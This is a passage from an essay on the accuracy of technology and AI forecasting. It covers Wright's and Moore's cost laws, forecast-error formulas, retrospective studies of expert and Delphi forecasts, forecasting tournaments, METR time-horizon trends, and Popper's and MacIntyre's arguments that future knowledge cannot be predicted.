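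Armstrong and Sotala advised forecasters to be much less certain about any date, and wider ranges would have improved the forecasts made by Good in 1970 and by researchers in 2022. But a range can also be too wide to be useful for planning. McCarthy's 1977 forecast, which has held up well, was that AI would take between five and 500 years.

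## Tests of methods for forecasting technology

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI, but researchers can test forecasting methods many times on other technologies. Many of these have decades of cost records, and some have old predictions whose dates have passed. Extending a price trend, the method used to predict when brain-equivalent hardware will be available, does fairly well in such tests, and better than asking experts when an invention will arrive.

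### Two laws of falling cost

People who study technology use the name Moore's law for a general rule that the cost of a product falls by the same proportion every year:

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−μt)

Here p₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the yearly rate of decline. With μ at 0.35, the cost halves about every two years.

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed that cost depends on experience instead of time:

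p = B × x^(−w)

B is a constant, x is the total number of units that manufacturers have made so far, and w describes how quickly they learn. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost drops by a fifth when w is 0.32.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They fitted each law to the data available up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

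Wright's law and Moore's law nearly tied because total production of almost every technology in the data grew roughly exponentially. If x grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with μ = w × g, and the two give the same forecast. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, and Wright's law was only slightly more accurate.

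Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if production sped up or slowed down. If the AI boom makes the output of AI chips grow faster than before, Wright's law implies that prices will also fall faster, while Moore's law implies that they will keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to tell which law would predict better. Most hardware forecasts project trends over time, as Moore's law does, and so implicitly assume that production will keep growing at its old pace.

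Forecast errors grow quickly the further ahead one forecasts. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range was four times the bottom for 2020 and nearly thirty times the bottom for 2030.

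### The error in a hardware date

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors ought to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the price this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price. The variance of the forecast error is then roughly

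K² × (t + t²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, t is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is the number of years of data. The t inside the brackets comes from shocks piling up. The t²/m comes from misjudging the average rate, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast.

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula for forecast errors on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each using only six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. A year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it, and once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast.

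The test favors the forecasting method because Farmer and Lafond left out technologies whose costs were not clearly falling. They removed 13 of their original 66 for this reason, including nuclear power, which a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known would become more expensive.

To apply the formula to a hardware date, suppose that a forecaster has 30 years of data and looks 20 years ahead, and that K is 0.15, the figure for solar panels:

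variance = 0.15² × (20 + 20²/30) = 0.0225 × 33.3 = 0.75

standard error = √0.75 ≈ 0.87

A standard error of 0.87 in the natural logarithm of cost is a factor of 2.4 in cost. If cost halves every two years, its logarithm falls by 0.35 a year, so the standard error in the date is 0.87 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.5 years.

Computer hardware improves faster than solar panels but less steadily. The table shows the same calculation with the rates and shocks that Farmer and Lafond measured for three kinds of hardware.

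| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | K | Standard error in the date | Allowing for runs of good and bad years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.5 years | 3.4 years |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.8 years | 3.8 years |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 3.2 years | 4.3 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 4.9 years | 6.6 years |

Uncertainty about the brain's computing power spreads the hardware date over 27 years. The comparable figure for prices is the 95% range, which is about four standard errors wide. In a 20-year forecast, that range is 10 years in the example, 15 for transistors with the allowance for runs, and 26 for memory chips. Uncertainty about the brain is therefore usually larger, but prices can matter as much for a technology as erratic as memory chips. In a ten-year forecast, the standard error in the example falls to 1.6 years, which gives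 a range of about 6 years, while the range due to the brain is still 27 years.

The formula also helps to show whether a forecast missed by chance or because its method was bad. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of how much computing power $1,000 would buy in 2020 was too high by a factor of about 100. With 30 years of data and the shocks typical of computer hardware, a miss that size over 15 years is two to three standard errors. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and his assumption of very fast growth is a better one.

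### When will it be invented?

Forecasters have mostly relied on judgement to predict when a machine that does not exist yet will be built, since a price curve does not give that date. Several researchers have later checked how accurate these predictions were.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that a panel of technologists and futurists rated fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communication correct. Albright suggests that capabilities in these fields were already rising steadily in 1967 and costs were falling, so Kahn and Wiener had a trend to extrapolate.

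Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar split. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article and an adventure novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to rate them from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

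The marking was lenient in some ways. A technology counted if a finished system had passed its tests anywhere in the world, even if no army used it, and a forecast for 2020 counted as right even if the technology had appeared fifteen years early. Kott and Perconti also did not look for important technologies that the forecasters had missed.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, were stricter about dates. They counted a forecast as a success only if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, or three years for a ten-year forecast. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, but only 14% of longer ones did. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates. Experts named more events that eventually happened, so they seem to be better at judging whether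 something will happen than when.

Much of the gap between 76% and 14% probably comes from how the forecasts were scored. The stricter rule is more relevant here because a predicted date for AI is a claim about timing.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, who had also worked on the 2013 study, applied the same 30% rule to 423 forecasts. They looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to spaceflight. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

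| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 49% |
| Judging trends without numbers | 42% |
| Models | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 31% |
| A random guess | 21% |
| Asking experts | 17% |

This time, forecasts of more than twenty years succeeded about as often (37%) as ten-year forecasts (34%). But the rule for success allows longer forecasts a larger error, so a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count as a success.

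Mullins concluded that every method beats guessing, but her test does not support this for experts. She tested only whether a method did clearly worse than a guess. The gap between 17% and 21% was too small to tell whether experts did worse, and that is not evidence that they did better. The advantage of measured trends over expert opinion is too large to be chance, but about half of the trend forecasts came from a single United Nations report on urban and rural populations, which change slowly and are easier to predict than inventions.

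Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy and found it hard to learn from, like the others. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives seven reasons:

1. Many forecasts are too vague to mark. One from 1964 expected "reliable" weather forecasts by 1988 without saying how accurate they had to be.
2. Others are precise, but nobody kept the figures needed to check them.
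3. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so their calibration is unknown.
4. There is usually no simple method to compare them with, so nobody knows how hard the questions were.
5. The forecasters often had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check.
6. Few studies were designed to show what made some forecasts better than others.
7. Past exercises may not resemble the forecasts that people want to make now.

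The lack of a baseline for comparison weakens the encouraging results most, as it did Kurzweil's score. An accuracy of 0.76 would be unimpressive if a newspaper reader in 1995 could have scored 0.70. Tests on cost data avoid most of these problems because prices are numbers and the researchers apply a fixed rule to every case, but these tests only work for things that already have a price.

### The Delphi method

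The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method from the late 1940s to keep the most senior or most talkative expert in a group from swaying the rest. The organisers send the same questions to experts who do not know who else is taking part. They then summarise the answers, along with the reasons given for extreme ones, and send the summary back so that everyone can reconsider. The process may run for several rounds.

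The best-known early example is Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). According to RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), 82 experts considered subjects such as medicine, space, weather control and artificial intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes a forecast from 1964 that by 2000 automation would have moved "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The wording leaves unclear how many services would be enough, or whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would count. The order was wrong in any case, because computers could do intellectual work before robots could do most household chores, as Moravec's picture of the rising water implied.

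Another forecast was that a central store of data with "wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. The internet could be said to have fulfilled this in any of several decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions.

Mullins could check 61 of the study's forecasts and counted 11 as successes. RAND is more positive, noting that many of the predictions came true, including artificial organs. Both judgements can be right, since an event can happen well outside the predicted period. The events that had happened came on average six years earlier than the experts predicted. Some may have happened before 1964. For example, the experts expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, which sounds like the bazooka of 1942, though they may have meant something else.

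Nearly all the expert forecasts that Mullins checked came from this one study, so her low score for experts mostly reflects a single panel in 1964. A later panel did better. In 1981, experts using the Delphi method considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions had turned out right thirty years later. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

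Delphi removes some of the social pressure from a discussion, but it cannot give the group knowledge that none of its members has. Experts who share a mistaken assumption may become more confident in it.

### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same precisely worded questions, and the organisers score the forecasts. This solves several of the problems Muehlhauser describes, but the forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

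In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts to forecast world politics one to 25 years ahead. When he published his results in a 2005 book, hardly any of the ten-year forecasts could be checked yet, and the forecasts he called long-term mostly covered three to five years. People often cite the book as showing that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. Muehlhauser notes that accuracy did fall towards chance, but by less than he had assumed from that claim.

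In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts, looking up to 25 years ahead, of two things that change slowly: national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts decades ahead, at least on some subjects, though questions like these have an easy default answer, that nothing will change.

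*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed an AI forecasting tournament with prize money, run by the site Metaculus, when 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. On the site's scale, zero means a forecast was no better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions with numerical answers. About 70% of the forecasts beat zero.

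Participants expected too little progress on AI benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Older forecasters such as Moravec made the opposite error on AI, expecting it too soon, and were about right on hardware. But most of the computing questions were about a ranking of supercomputers that mainly run scientific simulations, so they are a poor guide to AI hardware. Prieto found no sign that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead, but with such short spans we can learn little from this about the accuracy of forecasts for 2050.

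Leading forecasters and AI safety experts did better in a smaller Metaculus round in 2019 and 2020, averaging 1.77 on 11 numerical questions. They may have been more skilled or had easier questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, to forecast and debate. The participants badly underestimated spending on AI. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run of 2030 was about $100 million, and even forecasts near the top of the range were only about $250 million. By one estimate, GPT-4 cost some $50 million to train in 2022, already more than the group's forecast for 2024. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much computation in 2025. Even if computation had become three times cheaper by then, Grok 4 would have cost about $400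 million, four times the median forecast for 2030. Cotra's forecast, made two years before the tournament, was much closer.

The institute checked the tournament's early results in 2025 and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated how fast AI would progress. The superforecasters had estimated a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had estimated 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' good record in politics and economics evidently did not help them much with such a fast-changing technology.

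AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals. On Metaculus questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) treats this gap as a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. These questions have answers within months, so the ability to forecast decades ahead remains untested for both bots and people.

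### Extending the trend in AI's abilities

Forecasts that extend price trends have held up when tested, but most predictions of when something will be invented have not. This suggests measuring AI's abilities directly and extending that trend. In the best-known attempt, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems try the same tasks. A system's "time horizon" is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts.

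When METR published the trend in March 2025, the time horizon of the best AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly one hour. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from one hour. The time horizon would reach a month in mid-2029 if it doubled every seven months, or in the second half of 2027 if it doubled every four.

Both rates have had supporters. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed forecasts to their scenario *AI 2027*.

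METR's trend is much less reliable than the trend in transistor prices. It covers about seven years, and in the formula for cost forecasts, error in the estimated rate starts to matter more than the yearly shocks once the forecast extends further ahead than the data go back. The unit is also less stable. Farmer and Lafond observe that electricity makes a good test case because a kilowatt-hour never changes, whereas televisions have improved so much that comparing their prices over time means little. A time horizon depends on which tasks METR chose, and a system that can do most of the month-long tasks in the set might still fail at the jobs of people who do such tasks.

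The AI Futures Model, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues, is an attempt to forecast dates from such measurements. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", reached when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require. The team later saw weaknesses in this approach, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder and people disagree about whether the trend in horizons will speed up.

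In mid-2026 they added two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They prefer uplift. In a simplified version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and an automated coder at 20:

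(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19, or 4.2 doublings

4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

The wait depends heavily on the starting uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought its method made the figure too low. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, but people may well exaggerate how much a tool helps them. The wait would be 44 months with a starting uplift of 1.04 and 13 months with a starting uplift of 4.

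All three measures gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he found reassuring. He chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and the team acknowledged that they might have favoured inputs that confirmed their views. They also forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as was technically possible, ignoring delays that governments might impose.

Their dates have moved later and then earlier. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone, was 2030 in April 2025, though the model he was using then gave December 2028. By January 2026 he had moved to early 2032 and Kokotajlo to late 2029. According to FutureSearch, both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier in April 2026, partly because of METR's faster trend and partly because new coding systems impressed them. FutureSearch, which had been the most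 cautious forecaster for the scenario, moved from 2032 to 2031.

The score for the scenario's 2025 predictions depends on how they are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo first reported a pace of about 65%, which weights each category of prediction equally. If every prediction counts equally, the mean rises to 75% and the median to 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which had stayed closer to schedule. They had also imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals at the end of 2025, but the actual lead was two months at most. They had expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and saw no sign that it had.

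The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. By November 2026, however, the team was instead underestimating how much AI was speeding up AI progress.

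## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Karl Popper believed that some forecasts fail for a reason that better methods could never remove. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked what he called historicism, the idea that history follows laws or patterns from which people can foretell its course. His main target was Karl Marx, who expected capitalism to break down and socialism to replace it. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument in five steps:

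1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can do for history what theoretical physics does for physics.
5. Historicists want such a theory, so historicism fails.

Most of the dispute is about step 2, for which Popper gave two reasons. One is that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had known what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. Popper found this reason convincing but admitted that it wasn't a logical proof. His other reason, which he did regard as a proof, is that no scientific predictor,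 whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

He thought some social predictions were possible, such as an economist's conditional forecast of how a particular tax cut will affect growth over the next year. His argument ruled out predicting developments only to the extent that new knowledge might affect them.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control. His failure shows that new knowledge can ruin a forecast, but not that a better forecast was impossible. Someone who assumed that harvests would keep improving might have come closer without knowing what methods farmers would use.

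### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known illustration of Popper's first reason. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts to a companion that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes, with difficulty, a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that no one can predict an invention that consists essentially of a radically new concept, since the prediction would have to contain the concept.

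This is a narrower claim than Popper's, because many discoveries need no new concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts how the astronomers Adams and Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause Uranus's known departures from its expected orbit. Another astronomer, Galle, then found Neptune there. Adams and Le Verrier could predict the discovery because they already knew what a planet was and had a good theory of how planets move.

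People can also predict an invention by describing what it will do instead of how it will work. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted an easier way to move heavy loads without inventing anything. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, by the philosopher David Gordon, mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. Forecasts of human-level AI usually also describe what the machine will do. Turing described a conversation that a machine could one day hold, and left others to write the program.

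Nicholas Rescher, another philosopher, thought that people can't foresee even the questions future scientists will ask, let alone their inventions. New questions arise from the answers to old ones, so an earlier generation may lack the concepts needed to understand them. Aristotle couldn't have understood modern genetics without first learning the science it rests on. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* quotes Rescher's remark that forecasts of science suffer from a "normality bias", a tendency to expect the future to look familiar. Moravec showed a mild form of this bias when he expected people to code advanced AI by hand, since programmers of the time built most large systems that way.

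But Rescher thought that forecasters could gain reliability by giving up detail, because a forecast becomes less secure as it becomes more informative, other things being equal. According to the publisher's description of his *Predicting the Future*, a vast amount of successful prediction is possible, especially in applied fields such as medicine, meteorology and engineering. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction*, however, calls it fundamentally impossible to predict innovations in goods and services. That is plausible for the design of a particular product but much less so for its price, which has often followed a steady trend while the design changed completely.

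### Can a predictor predict itself?

Popper published his other reason in a 1950 paper on indeterminism and developed it in *The Open Universe*, which he largely wrote by 1962 but published only in 1982. According to Takács, who has written on this paradox and free will, the 1950 version drew on the logician Kurt Gödel's work.

Suppose a computer has to work out everything it will have calculated by tomorrow evening. It has to simulate itself, and since it is running the simulation, the simulation must include another simulation, and so on. Even with perfect information about its own state, it could not finish before it had actually done the calculations. Popper applied the same reasoning to a whole society. Scientists who exchange results are in effect one large predictor, so they can't work out in advance everything they will come to know.

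In the 1960s other writers, including the philosopher Michael Scriven, found a simpler version. Machine A must write down at noon whether machine B will display a 0 or a 1 at one o'clock. B reads A's answer and displays the opposite. However fast A is and however much information it has about B, its answer will be wrong, because the prediction changes the outcome. B's behaviour is still regular, and an observer who kept the prediction from B could easily get it right.

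The biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books and accepted that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. But forecasters rarely need certainty or a complete account of the future. A computer that can't simulate itself in advance can still estimate that it will finish copying a file in about ten minutes, because the estimate leaves out nearly everything else the computer is doing.

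Predictions that change their own outcome are a more practical problem. McDonough points out that Marx's published analysis of how capitalism would fail gave capitalists a handbook for preventing it. A forecast can also help itself come true. From the 1990s, chip companies used Moore's law as a target and published shared roadmaps so that the makers of equipment and materials would have the next generation of tools ready on time. A forecast that AI is close could attract investment that hastens AI's arrival, or alarm governments into delaying it. Unlike eclipse forecasters, people who forecast AI have to allow for such reactions.

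### Objections to the argument

Gordon mainly objects, in Mises Wire, that step 2 is true only because of how Popper uses words. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people don't have yet, then nobody has it now, but that doesn't show that people will ever gain any. He compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody knows the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer.

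A defender of Popper could use the definition to protect step 2 from the example of Neptune, by saying that the calculation was the real discovery and that Galle merely confirmed it. But then every successful prediction of a discovery would count as the discovery itself, and no evidence could show that step 2 is false.

Popper might answer that he had only said "if" human knowledge grows, and Gordon himself would bet that it will. That bet is sensible, but only because unexpected discoveries have kept changing history and we expect this to continue. Popper therefore needs a little of the historical extrapolation that he objects to in others.

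Veli Virmajoki, who writes on the philosophy of science at the University of Turku, observes in *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science* (2023) that these arguments assume science will change radically, which is only one possibility. He also thinks they focus too much on the exact results of research. Governments pay for expensive fusion experiments because they expect to learn whether fusion power can be commercially useful, not because they can predict the outcome. Similarly, an AI developer can have good reason to think that a larger training run will show whether scale is enough for some task, without knowing the answer in advance.

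Virmajoki also discusses a version of the argument that concerns evidence instead of concepts. Suppose a theory implies that scientists will discover some surprising fact. According to this version, if we don't already believe the fact, we can't have enough reason to believe the theory, and once scientists have found the fact, it is too late to predict it. Neptune is a counterexample to this version too, because astronomers had excellent reasons to trust Newton's theory long before anyone used it to find a planet.

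The philosopher Peter Urbach doubted in 1978 that any of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. The most doubtful inference in this argument is from step 2 to step 3, though McDonough finds it straightforward. People can often predict a total without being able to predict its parts. Popper's own theory of probability, as Maynard Smith's review describes it, provides an example. Nobody can predict a particular toss of a penny, but the penny has a propensity of one-half to land heads, so about half of a large number of tosses will be heads. Unpredictable discoveries make history unpredictable only in the respects that depend on which discoveries people make and when.

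### Contents, dates and probabilities

The argument is strongest against forecasts of what a discovery will contain. Nobody could have predicted the design of the Transformer in 2010 without inventing it. AI forecasters usually predict when somebody will find a design that works, rather than what the design will be.

Predicting when a discovery will be made doesn't require knowing its content, so MacIntyre's argument doesn't rule it out. But the argument does prevent forecasters from using the most obvious method, adding up the time each remaining step will take, because they can't count the missing ideas without knowing what they are. They have to use other evidence, such as how long similar problems have taken or a measured trend in what AI systems can do. The tests of invention forecasts showed that people tend to do this badly. That record is evidence of practical difficulty, not impossibility,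 and some long-range forecasts did get the date roughly right.

The physicist David Deutsch argues that we cannot predict future knowledge even in terms of probabilities. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he uses "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can know yet. Popper had already used "prophecy" in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that scientists can foretell eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and that human societies are neither. Deutsch adds that people in 1900 had not thought of the internet or nuclear power at all, rather than considering them unlikely. On his view, a statement such as "there is a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040" is a prophecy that only appears precise.

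Deutsch is right that nobody can list every possible invention and divide up the probability among them. But AI forecasters don't have to, because they are asking about one event that they can already describe. If someone who makes many such forecasts is well calibrated, their probabilities are useful even without an explanation behind them. AI forecasters lack evidence that they are calibrated over decades, which is a reason to give their probabilities less weight but doesn't show that the probabilities are meaningless.

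### Moore's law and inventions nobody could describe

Moore's law is the clearest case of a successful forecast that depended on unknown inventions. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, expected the number of components on a chip to settle into doubling about every two years. Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 had roughly 5,000 transistors. Each of the two large chips in Nvidia's Blackwell processor, which the company announced in 2024, has 104 billion. That is about 20 million times as many:

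log₂(20,000,000) ≈ 24 doublings in 50 years, or one every 2.1 years

Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, but he could not have described the many inventions that made this possible. Among other things, engineers replaced aluminium wiring with copper, turned the transistor's channel on its edge so that the gate could control it from three sides, and learned to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which they make by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin.

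The combined effect of many inventions is easier to predict than the effect of one. Suppose that a decade's progress depends on 100 independent projects, each equally likely to fail or to achieve twice the average. The total will typically differ from its expected value by only about 10%. If progress depends on one such project, the typical error is 100%. Real projects aren't independent, but there are many of them, and engineers who fail with one approach can try another because the market will pay for the result.

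Popper would have warned against calling this a law. He thought that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, and that historicists were wrong to treat trends as laws of nature. Armstrong and Sotala suggest looking for those conditions by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. They found that Moore's law seemed to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. A careful forecaster would therefore say that transistor counts will probably keep rising at about the same rate if those conditions last. This is close to the conditional predictions that Popper accepted.

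Popper's warning still has some force for hardware forecasts. Transistor counts kept to the trend, but computing power per dollar did not keep doubling every year, and Kurzweil's forecast for 2020 failed because he assumed it would. Forecasters can allow for such changes by studying past errors, as Farmer and Lafond did with cost trends. Popper was right that a trend doesn't justify certainty about the future, but if he also meant that nobody can base a useful forecast on one, the cost records are evidence against that claim.

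Popper's argument therefore barely weakens the hardware premise of a hardware forecast. It does not affect the brain premise, because how much computation the brain performs is a fact about the present. If the argument seriously weakens the forecast, it must do so through the third premise, about software.

### Steady work and insight

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish insight from "grind", by which they mean a lot of hard work and money. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video game companies, for example, have to combine art, design and programming, and their release dates are often too optimistic but seldom ridiculous. Managers also estimate the length of projects quite well, as long as they aren't directly involved. Armstrong and Sotala call Moore's law perhaps the ultimate example of grind.

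Insight is much harder to predict, and they advise wider margins of error wherever a forecast depends on it. AI is harder still to forecast because nobody knows which insights are missing. The date would be easier to estimate if any one of several insights would be enough, but a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming this. They think proposals to copy a brain in software are among the few that make a convincing case for reaching AI by grind alone, because the work consists largely of better scanning, more detailed modelling and faster computers.

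In a 2012 essay, Deutsch argued that human-level AI must be possible, since a universal computer can in principle simulate anything a brain does, but that the field had made no progress towards it in sixty years. He thought researchers first needed a philosophical advance, an explanation of how people create new explanations, and that faster computers would not supply it. McCarthy had similarly complained in the 1970s that the field was missing ideas, though he expected them to come from science rather than philosophy.

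Since 2012, developers have built systems that converse, write software and prove theorems without the theory that Deutsch asked for. They trained large networks on a lot of data and found out afterwards what the networks could do. This weakens his case, because it shows that people can produce abilities they can't explain. Deutsch can reply that none of these systems has a person's full creativity, and human-level AI had not arrived by December 2026. But his theory gave no reason to expect the systems to become this capable.

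Training also complicates MacIntyre's argument. Developers can predict roughly how well a language model will perform, even though nobody can list in advance everything it will learn. Zhang and colleagues used the scores of earlier models to estimate how well later ones could do, and their estimates were fairly accurate on most of their tests. Forecasts like this extend to the next few generations of models, and they don't show which score, if any, would amount to human-level AI.

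Progress in software is therefore partly predictable, but probably less so than progress in chips. Two changes, one of them the switch to Transformers, accounted for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculated. With so few large contributions, the rate of progress averages out much less. Forecasters will overestimate progress in the next period if they measure the rate over a period that includes one of these large changes, and underestimate it if they measure between them.

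### The Riemann hypothesis

To show how hard it is to predict insight, Armstrong and Sotala asked in 2012 how anyone could estimate when mathematicians would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when a proof will come. The only hint Armstrong and Sotala could offer was the problem's age, which suggested that a proof probably wasn't imminent. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis fourteen years later.

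The age of the problem gives slightly more than a hint. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so by 2012 it had been open for 153 years. If we know nothing else, we can treat 2012 as a random moment in the time between the question and its answer. The chance of an answer within the next r years is then

r / (153 + r)

For r = 14, this gives 14/167, or about 8%. The same rule gives an even chance of a proof within 153 years and an 80% range from 17 to about 1,400 years. The proof came slightly before the start of that range, so it was somewhat surprising. The rule could assign it a probability without any knowledge of how the proof would work, but such a probability is of little use to a planner, since the range covers more than a thousand years.

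People with more information did no better. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to take about thirty years to solve a famous open problem of this kind, and it took less than two. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a test on which progress was measurable, was also far too low. Armstrong and Sotala were right that the date was very hard to predict. They chose their example fourteen years in advance, which makes it a fairer test than one chosen after the result was known.

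One could object that AI has turned mathematical insight into routine work. If AI's ability to prove theorems rises steadily with computing power, a forecaster might predict when it will solve problems of a given difficulty, just as Moore predicted transistor counts. This may become possible, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis alone is weak evidence for it. Nobody can reliably measure how difficult an unsolved problem is, and the proof did not come simply from running a machine for longer. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

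The proof doesn't refute Popper or MacIntyre, since nobody wrote down its contents ahead of time. It is also little evidence of when any insights that human-level AI needs will arrive. Riemann's question was exact and a computer could check each step of a proposed answer, whereas researchers looking for the missing parts of AI have no agreed question and no such check. The proof shows that AI can now help supply ideas that had escaped mathematicians for more than 160 years. If AI can do the same for AI research, the missing insights may come sooner than past experience suggests, although in experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, AI still had trouble with such open-ended research.

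### Uncertainty and late dates

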